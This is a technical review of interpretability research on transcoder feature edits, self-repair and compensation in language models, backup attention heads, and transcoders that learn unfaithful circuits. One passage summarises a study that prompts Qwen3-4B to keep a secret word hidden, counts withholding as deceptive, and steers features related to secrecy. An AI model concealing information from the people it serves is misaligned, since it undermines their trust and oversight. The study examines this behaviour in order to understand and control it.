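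The addition graph comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It again has separate routes. In the route that computes the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" group, which promotes sums ending in 5. Another route uses features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to estimate the sum at roughly 92. Together the two routes give 95.

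When the researchers suppressed the "_6" features, the whole last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. An edit that merely damaged the model's arithmetic would probably not produce such an orderly mistake.

But the same reasoning fails for the "_9" features. Without them, the last digit should come from 6 + 6, making the answer 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The more reliable result is that both edits changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

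Other edits to the same prompt also fit the graph. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size route but not the last-digit route. Negatively steering the "_6 + _9" group spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Doing the same to the features for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range, perhaps because the model then relied mainly on the rough estimate of 92.

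### Two checks on 20 prompts

A few chosen examples can't show how often graphs are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran two broader checks, each on 20 prompts, in which they ablated every feature in turn.

The first check measured how much each ablation changed the model's output, using the KL divergence between the original and edited next-token probabilities. This is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two distributions differ. The check then compared three predictors of the change: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence, which also counts paths through other features. With all quantities on a log scale, influence correlated best with the size of the change, followed by the direct edge and then activation.

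This ranking supports the graphs, because influence depends on the multi-step paths they trace. If an edit spread through the real model by quite different routes, counting those paths should have made the predictions worse than those from direct edges alone.

The second check measured the effects of features on one another. The researchers worried that components inactive on the original prompt might switch on after an edit and dampen its effect. For a feature that reads from layer $i$, they edited layers $i$ to $i+2$ and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed, relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72. In plots for three example prompts, few pairs of features had a strong influence score but no effect, or a weak score but a strong effect.

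A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it shows that stronger connections in the graph tend to have stronger effects in the model, but not that the effects have the predicted size. If later layers canceled half of every effect, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Influence scores have no sign, so the researchers had to compare them with absolute changes, and the check can't tell whether a feature raises or lowers another one as predicted. The result is good evidence that the graphs identify the right connections over short distances, but Ameisen and colleagues found much weaker agreement many layers after an edit.

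### Studies from 2026

More recent studies compare circuit features with other features edited in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen did this in their experiments on planning, where features for a word such as "accountant" help the model choose "an" over "a". They selected features that were active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of their ten strongest examples.

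They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by 5 where it had failed. Boosting them greatly improved performance on examples that needed "an". Setting random features to zero occasionally did harm too, but multiplying random features by 5 didn't help. In line with this, more of the influence in the graphs passed through the planning features when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed. For "a", where the edits had little effect, the gap was smaller and reversed.

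Mao and colleagues applied a similar test to models that manage an AI agent's memory. They separated three tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding how to update the stored facts, and using those facts to answer. They identified recurring circuit features on 70% of their data and tested them on the other 30%. The table shows the difference in effect between setting the top ten circuit features to zero and setting random features to zero, measured by the change in the probability of the model's preferred tokens.

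| Model | Extracting facts | Updating memory | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The near-zero results are useful too, because they show that the test can fail to confirm a traced circuit. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the 95% intervals for extracting and answering include zero, although the researchers traced circuits for those tasks in the same way. The smallest Gemma-3 model shows the same contrast between tasks, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model family. Some of the larger differences may be inflated, because the random features may write less than the circuit features.

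Mao and colleagues also found a group of late features that the 8B model uses for both extracting and answering. Removing this group at layer 34 lowered the answer's probability about 47 times as much as removing a random feature from that layer. Removing a random feature may have very little effect, so the drop could still be modest. As in the greater-than circuit, the edit came near the end of the model, so few later layers could change in response.

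In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) edited earlier layers. They found 31 features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to years in general, concentrated in layers 4 to 7. They expected that suppressing these features would move the model away from answers that name a year. To suppress them, they added 1 to each activation and multiplied the result by −2, so an activation of 3 became −8.

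For questions about 2020, the original model slightly favoured answers that named the year over relative ones, such as those about the most recent winner. The probability of relative answers minus that of dated ones was −0.052. The edit raised this difference to +0.036, while editing 31 random features left it at −0.050. After the edit, the difference was positive for every year tested. For answers with no time reference, the corresponding difference rose towards zero but stayed negative, so the prediction held only in part.

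The random features are a useful control, but the formula changes strongly active features more than weakly active ones, so if the random features were less active, they also received a smaller edit. Govindan and colleagues warn that single-layer edits may not give precise control, because the model seems to process time in parallel across several layers.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, studied Qwen3-4B with prompts that gave it a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. They called a response deceptive if the model withheld the word when asked. They traced features related to secrecy and kept the 112 that flipped the model's behaviour on a prompt when steered. They then steered the ten most common of these by adding or subtracting five times their activation (steering factors of 6 and −4).

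With the negative factor, the model revealed the word on every prompt where it had originally withheld it. With the positive factor, it withheld the word on 21% of the prompts where it had originally revealed it. But it also revealed the word on half of the prompts where it had originally withheld it, the opposite of what the features' labels suggest. Some of the effect may therefore come from a large edit disrupting the model, regardless of the edit's direction.

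Another weakness is that the researchers used the same kind of steering to select the features and to evaluate them, so some success was guaranteed. A further experiment is more convincing. Two of the ten features had far more connections to the others in the graph, so Lim and colleagues expected this pair to have an unusually strong effect. Suppressing the pair worked on 100% of prompts, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 pairs of the other eight features. Amplifying it worked on 17.3%, compared with 3.7%. All ten features had passed the same selection test, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference.

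Some studies from that year do not offer comparable evidence. Yang and colleagues, for example, inspected the changes in their model's predictions only qualitatively and ran their edits on transcoders instead of the original MLPs.

### Direct edges are nearly certain to pass

Ameisen and colleagues point out that an edit is almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention patterns are frozen. Only indirect effects, which pass through components that can change in response to the edit, are a real test.

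This weakens some of the results above. In the acronym example, editing a word's features was almost guaranteed to reduce the letter features. Even the independence of the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups is partly built in, since a missing direct edge implies almost no direct effect, but the lack of a strong indirect effect is still informative. The changes in the logits and the answer of 98 are better tests because they depend on how later layers handled the edit.

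The correlation of 0.72 covers both feature pairs with direct edges and pairs connected only through other features. It probably overstates how well graphs predict indirect effects, because direct edges are easy to confirm.

The planning experiments of Hanna and Ameisen provide stronger evidence, because their edits had much less effect when all other features were frozen. This doesn't prove that the effect passed through features for saying "a" or "an", as it does in the graphs, because the test froze all the other features at once.

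The same researchers also found that edits can contradict an appealing hypothesis. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete rhyming couplets and suspected that features for the rhyme, active at the end of the first line, help the model plan the second. They multiplied these features by −3 and inserted features for a different rhyme at seven times their original activation. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model completed ordinary rhymes correctly about 60% of the time.

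Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models had planned the whole line around the new rhyme. If they had, the words before the rhyme should have made it easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the models towards the new rhyme again. The models reached it about as often from the original line as from the line written under steering. The edit therefore confirmed that the features affect the rhyming word, but not that they shape the rest of the line. Because the method separated these two claims, it can do more than confirm what researchers expect.

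### The layer range is often chosen for its effect

Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer of each acronym edit for its effect on the logit, which probably exaggerates that effect. They had a practical reason to vary the range of layers, since no single range captures everything a group of cross-layer features does.

The choice of layer range affects the size of the reported effects more than their pattern, because the researchers chose the range by looking at the logit, not at whether the other supernodes changed as the graph predicted. In the basketball example, the choice of range alone does not easily explain the separation between the two routes.

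The 2026 studies of Qwen-3 and Gemma 2 avoid the problem because they used per-layer transcoders, which have no end layer to choose. Their edits still covered several layers because the selected features came from different layers. The results are evidence about a set of features spread over the model, and usually not about a single layer.

### Groups of features and large negative factors

Critics can also object that the edits are too coarse and too strong. Some effects appeared only with large negative factors, such as −5 for the feature that promotes "A" in the acronym example. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc. When they inserted a feature that had been inactive on the prompt, they often needed activations well above its normal range.

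Their explanation is that the edits are incomplete, even when the graph describes the mechanism correctly. A graph tends to contain many features with similar roles that each contribute a little, so they edit features in groups. The groups differ in size and in the strength of their connections, so one factor doesn't suit all of them.

Mao and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation. If an edit is weak because it leaves similar features in place, removing more of those features should strengthen the edit, even without negative factors. For extracting facts, the gap between circuit and random features grew from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with 100 in the 8B model, and from 0.351 with ten to 0.426 with 50 in the 14B model. In the 4B model it hardly changed beyond 20 features. The larger models seem to spread this computation over more features, which would make any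 small edit incomplete.

A successful edit to a group of features confirms the role of the group but not of each feature in it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is very coarse. In principle, a graph yields a separate prediction for every feature at every layer, but in their case studies they mostly check whether groups change in the expected direction.

Researchers might also need large factors to see a clear change because later layers offset part of every edit, even one that removes every relevant feature. A larger factor or a larger group of features may overcome this, but a successful result doesn't show whether the original edit was incomplete or later layers had partly offset it.

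## The view that later layers compensate for what is removed

Other researchers think some single-layer edits have weak effects because later layers compensate for what is removed. In some experiments, later layers change their output enough to restore more than half of the lost signal. The drop after the edit then reflects only what later layers don't replace, which can be much less than the component contributes in an ordinary run.

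Compensation can also distort comparisons between components. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit, and later layers restore 70% of that amount when a researcher removes it. Another component adds 0.6, and later layers restore none of it. Removing either one lowers the logit by 0.6, so they look equally important when ranked by ablation effect.

### Parallel paths and backups

Removing a component can have little effect because of redundancy, where another component already writes similar information and its output doesn't change after the removal. This differs from backup, where the other component normally writes little but writes more after the removal.

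Suppose the right answer leads its closest rival by 4 logits, and two redundant components each supply 2 of them. Removing one cuts the lead to 2, so the model's answer stays the same but the change in logits shows the component's full direct effect. Now suppose one component supplies all 4, and a backup in a later layer supplies 3 when that component is removed. The lead falls by only 1, so the change in logits understates the component's direct effect. Repeating the edit with later layers frozen would show the full drop of 4.

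*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) documents redundancy between features of sparse autoencoders, which, unlike transcoders, break down a single activation instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. In standard sparse autoencoders, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to pairs whose write directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The paired features' encoders had little in common, so two such features may fire for different reasons and overlap only on some prompts. In one test, two similar writes raised the same token's logit by 0.556 and 0.611 on average. Chains of similar features in successive layers can overlap in the same way.

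### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-documented backups are attention heads. In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. The researchers who first mapped this circuit found other heads that do the same job when the name movers are removed, and called them backup name movers.

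Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backups compensate for removed name movers. The correct name's logit normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85, so the response offset about two-thirds of the loss.

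These heads are partly redundant and partly backups. They already contributed 0.57 before the edit, but removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Parallel paths whose effects add up would give a ratio of 1.

The team that discovered the backups suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might train it to work without those parts. A later experiment ruled out dropout as a general explanation.

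### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. On each prompt they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer on the top token's logit before and after the edit, and added up the changes:

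$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{m > \ell} \big(\text{DE}_m^{\text{after}} - \text{DE}_m^{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $\text{DE}_m$ is the direct effect of an attention or MLP layer $m$ after the edited layer $\ell$. The normalization factor stays fixed, so the sum includes only changes in what later layers write.

McGrath et al. expected that ablating a layer would lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

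Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A straight line relating direct effect to compensation fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past layer 13. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did great damage because later layers depend on their output.

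Only part of the compensation came from attention layers. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top token, and they lowered it less when a layer that promotes the token was removed. By layer 23, almost all the compensation took this form. It doesn't require backup components that stay dormant until the edit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is opposition that was present before the edit.

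Replacing a whole layer is a much larger edit than changing one feature, and these prompts covered only factual recall. The results show that compensation can be large, but not that every small edit triggers it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested smaller edits on a wider range of text. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using a million tokens of general training text for many of the models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

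Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the direct effect didn't clearly predict the effect of ablation. A researcher therefore can't multiply a measured drop by a standard factor to recover a component's original contribution.

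#### Final normalization

Even some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP reads their output. The only remaining explanation was the final normalization. If an edit changes the normalization factor from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

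Removing a head usually shortens the stream, because its output tends to point the same way as the rest. This makes $\sigma'$ smaller and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the 2% change in scale reduces the drop in the logit by more than half, from 0.5 to 0.21.

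Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The share also depends on what researchers measure, because normalization amplifies the logits of rival tokens too. If the strongest rival has a logit of 13 and the head didn't affect it, the correct token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, close to the 1.5 it would be with $\sigma$ fixed. This may be one reason Ahmad and colleagues, who measured differences between groups of tokens, attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalization.

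The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream became shorter on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on every token when the researchers set the head's output to zero.

#### Anti-erasure neurons

Another part of self-repair comes from MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier component and do so less once that component is removed, as the later MLP did in case A of the toy example. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

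A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, but for one head in a late layer, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. Different prompts involved different neurons. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely canceled out.

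For transcoder experiments, this means the response to a small edit may be spread over features that differ from prompt to prompt. A researcher who finds a feature that compensates for the edit on one prompt wouldn't necessarily know where to look on the next.

### Why compensation might arise

Compensation for missing parts seems wasteful, because nobody removes parts of a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can work without it. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, under which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. If one head fails to do a task, the information that triggers the task remains in the stream, and a later head can respond to it.

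The backup name movers offer some support for this hypothesis. They started moving names when they received the residual stream that the primary name movers normally read. If the hypothesis is right, they are ordinary heads that usually do little because the primary name movers have already moved the name. But the hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda saw no clear self-repair for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, or for heads that attend to the previous token.

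Neighbouring layers also oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones, which might help explain why steering often requires extreme amplification.

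In their causal tests, a layer corrected more strongly when the layer before it wrote more. Deleting a write would then also remove part of the next layer's correction, so the net effect would be smaller than the write itself. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern even though it has backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain all compensation.

Rushing and Nanda also caution that ablation, like any other edit, can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of that state, just as some is a side effect of normalization.

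### Conditional Co-Ablation

Many methods for finding circuits measure each component's importance in an intact model, so a backup that does nothing until another component fails may look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues' method, Conditional Co-Ablation (CoAx), searches for backups by removing the known circuit and measuring which other components gain importance.

1. Choose a primary set $\mathcal{S}$, such as the three name movers.
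2. With $\mathcal{S}$ in place, remove each other head $u$ in turn and record the change in the logits, $a_u$.
3. Remove $\mathcal{S}$, then also remove each head $u$ in turn and record the further change, $b_u$.
4. Score each head by how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(b_u) - \mathcal{E}(a_u)$$

5. Add the heads with the highest scores to the circuit.

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a logit change by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over the tested positions. A shift that raises every logit equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head's score is the change in its effect between the two conditions, so a head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8, and even an important head scores zero if its effect is 0.9 in both.

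Gong and colleagues use a simple construction to show why the third step is necessary. In it, a signal reaches the output if either the primary path or the backup supplies it. While the primary path works, removing the backup head changes nothing, just as removing a head with no function would. These two heads, the backup and the one with no function, can also have the same activation and gradient, so no score based only on these measurements in the intact model can separate them. Attribution graphs have a related limitation, since they miss features that are off on the unedited prompt.

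#### Results on GPT-2 small

The main test was whether CoAx could pick out the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads. Gong and colleagues measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. CoAx scored 0.941. The best method based on the intact model scored 0.665, and the best method based only on the model with its name movers removed scored 0.767.

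To check whether any similar damage would expose the same heads, they removed other sets of three heads. From 5,000 random sets, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in effect on the output. With these sets, CoAx scored only 0.40, slightly below chance. When they froze the normalization factors, the score rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalization wasn't responsible for the result either.

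The researchers then tested whether the eight highest-scoring heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers and freezing the eight heads at their original outputs. They also measured incompleteness, the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. "Effect after removal" in the table ranks heads by their importance once the name movers are gone, without subtracting their earlier importance.

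| Heads chosen by | ROC-AUC | Further margin loss when frozen | Incompleteness after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect after removal | 0.758 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Earlier research (known backups) | n/a | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Without any additional heads, incompleteness was 0.47. CoAx halved it, but the simpler ranking reduced it further by adding heads that contribute almost nothing to the repair. So a low incompleteness score doesn't show that a method has found the right components. The freezing test is better evidence because it blocks the response itself.

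CoAx's selection also differs from the known backups. When the researchers removed each group along with the name movers, the margins differed by 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads. That is a modest improvement, given an original margin of only 2.57. CoAx's advantage over random heads was clearer in the overall output distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47.

#### Other circuits and models

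Few circuits have known backups to check CoAx scores against. In 12 further tests covering four types of circuit in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues instead compared the scores with the behaviour lost when they froze each head. The two rankings of heads agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect. CoAx scores are therefore a weak guide to how much an individual head repairs outside the name-mover circuit.

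The heads that CoAx chose to complete induction circuits also did better than random heads in all eight other models tested, which came from six architecture families. They did better than each model's own next induction heads, a stricter comparison, in five of the eight. This supports the general approach, but a researcher could often do about as well by choosing more heads with the same known function.

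### Skipping whole layers

How many later layers react to an edit may depend on where it takes place. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time, let the change spread through the model, and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the stream changed:

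$$\frac{\|c_l - \bar{c}_l\|}{\|c_l\|}, \qquad l > s$$

Here $c_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\bar{c}_l$ is the vector it adds after the skip. They took the largest value across all tokens and problems so a layer that matters only occasionally would still count.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had much less influence on later layers, although it affected the model's prediction about as much. The researchers also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. In that test, skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect, apart from a few at the very top. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token, with each layer working largely independently.

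After an early edit, many later layers can amplify, redirect or offset the change, so the final effect depends heavily on the rest of the model and is weak evidence about the edited layer alone. A late edit should be easier to interpret because its total effect is closer to its direct effect, but it also tests less of the model.

Late edits can still trigger compensation. McGrath and colleagues found the most regular compensation at layer 23 of 32, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even in the last layer. These findings can be compatible with the results above, because a layer can offset a logit change without changing much overall. Suppose a later layer writes a vector of length 10 and the edit changes it by 0.5. The relative change is only 5%, but if the change points along the right token's unembedding vector, it could offset most of what one feature contributes.

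The boundary may not always lie at the midpoint. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran similar layer-skipping experiments, mainly on Qwen3 models. They found that removing components from the middle layers disrupted later computation more than removing components from other layers.

### Evidence on transcoder features

Almost all of this evidence comes from removing attention heads or whole layers. A transcoder feature is a much smaller part of a model, and it replaces MLP computation, whereas the best-documented backups are attention heads. Removing one feature might change too little to trigger a backup. Similar features may also already supply the same information, in which case a weak effect would reflect redundancy.

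McGrath and colleagues left open whether a Hydra effect exists for features, and no one appears to have published a direct test on transcoder features since. Such a test would need to compare a feature's direct and total effects and identify which later features account for the difference. Most transcoder studies report only the total effect.

In the closest existing comparison, freezing other features made the effects of Hanna and Ameisen's planning edits much weaker. If those features had mainly compensated for the edits, freezing them should have made the effects stronger. The comparison covers only one behaviour in one model family, and some features may still have offset part of the change, but it shows that other features don't mainly compensate for every feature edit.

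Experiments on sparse autoencoder features also show that compensation has limits. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing groups of features at the last token of a prompt lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type. In one combination, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The rest of the model couldn't replace these groups, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether later layers restored part of the signal. Removing a whole group may also remove the features that would have compensated for the loss of any single feature in it.

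## The view that transcoders can assign a computation to the wrong layer

A transcoder feature can sit at a different layer from the one where the model does the corresponding work. Training rewards a transcoder for accurate reconstruction and for using few active features, and several arrangements of features across layers may satisfy both aims. A feature's layer may then reflect which arrangement best met those aims rather than where the model performs the step. Researchers usually assume that the two layers match, whether they take an edit as confirming a circuit or as triggering compensation.

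If a transcoder assigns a computation to the wrong layer, a single-layer edit can mislead researchers even if no later layer compensates for it. The edit changes the model's residual stream and has a real effect, but researchers attribute that effect to a step that the model performs elsewhere or not at all.

### Seven Copenhagen features or one

Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole chain. The average path length from the prompt to the answer is 3.7 in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

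Such chains partly reflect the growth of the residual stream, which forces later layers to keep amplifying early signals. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each layer that amplifies a signal, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of that amplification with one feature's decoders.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues that cross-layer transcoders have an advantage because they separate new features from those carried forward, whereas per-layer transcoders learn what is conceptually one computation again at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues add a practical benefit. With per-layer transcoders, researchers can't trace a long chain back past a layer whose transcoder lacks the relevant feature, and cross-layer transcoders help avoid this problem.

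They also acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder may misrepresent the original model's mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the city and country features keep reinforcing one another. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions, which would be an error if the original model works this way.

Suppose, in a simplified chain, that the first Copenhagen feature writes a signal of 1 and each of six later layers adds half of the signal it receives. The signal grows to $1.5^6$, or about 11.4. Removing any one of the six amplifying features, with later layers free to respond, lowers it by a third, to $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. Removing the first feature eliminates the signal entirely. These drops add up to 300%, so they can't be each layer's share of the computation.

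With a cross-layer transcoder, all seven writes may belong to one feature at layer 1. Removing only that feature's write to the fourth layer in the chain lowers the final signal by the same third, because the edit subtracts the same vector. A researcher using per-layer transcoders would report the effect of a layer 4 feature, and one using the cross-layer transcoder would report the effect of a layer 1 feature, although both made the same change to the model.

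### A Boolean model with a known mechanism

Merging seven similar features may be harmless if they all carry the same information, but merging steps that do different things is more serious. To show that a transcoder can do this, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked.

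The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Layer 0 computes the four values in the first line, and layer 1 combines them into the answer $i$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the first XOR contributes 1 to the sum. If both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1, but if only one is true, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. Each value has its own direction in the residual stream.

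Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any features at layer 1. Eight features at layer 0 acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

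A per-layer transcoder also achieved perfect reconstruction, but its layer 1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer circuit instead goes from the inputs to the answer in a single step, even though the real model fails to produce the answer when the connection between its two MLPs is broken.

Edits would show the difference. For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. In simplified form, one cross-layer feature writes $e$ and $g$ to the output of layer 0, and $i$ to the output of layer 1. The table compares the value of $i$ that this feature's decoders imply after an edit with the value in the real model, where layer 1 recomputes its output after the edit.

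| Write subtracted | $i$ implied by the decoders | $i$ in the real model |
|---|---|---|
| At layer 0 only | 1 | 0 |
| At layer 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| At both layers | 0 | −1 |

Editing layer 0 reveals the dependence that the cross-layer circuit omits. The result of editing layer 1 matches the prediction, but it would also match if the circuit were right, so this edit can't detect the error. Subtracting both writes counts the feature's effect on $i$ twice.

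The lookup table in this example is unusually small. It needs four features, one for each true case, while the two-step method needs five neurons. If the model checked ten XORs instead of two, the table would need 1,024 features and the two-step method would need 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that larger problems may force a transcoder to represent the intermediate steps.

In a discussion of the work, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing values other than +1 and −1. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d$, for example, the real model gives $e = 3$ and $i = 2$, although the second XOR is false. A table learned from the 16 original inputs might not reproduce these values. Lange and colleagues apply a stricter standard, because two different mechanisms could give the same answers even on unfamiliar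 inputs.

### How the sparsity penalty rewards shortcuts

An early feature that is already active can write to additional layers with little or no extra sparsity penalty. In a cross-layer transcoder with a TopK activation function, the constraint limits only the number of active features, so extra decoders don't count toward it.

The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. With $N$ decoders of equal length, this grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, and the tanh function flattens the growth further. Suppose the value inside the tanh is 1 for a feature with one decoder, which gives a penalty of 0.76. A second decoder of the same length raises the value to 1.41 and the penalty to 0.89. The shortcut therefore adds 0.13 to the penalty, about a sixth of the 0.76 that a separate feature at the later layer would add.

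A shortcut still has to reconstruct the later layer's output well, so the transcoder may need a separate feature if an early feature can't predict that output. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that making the transcoder match every layer's output, not just the model's final output, would keep its mechanism close to the original model's, but the Boolean example shows that matching every layer isn't always enough.

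### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues then looked for the bias in GPT-2 small. They trained both kinds of transcoder on 100 million tokens. Each had about 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were typically active. To make the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, summing the loss over all layers.

In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The activations were the same for both, so they don't seem to be the cause of the imbalance.

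This pattern isn't universal. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with a shared budget of 360 active features per token, an average of ten per layer. The number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. From layer 5 to layer 27, this number largely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85.

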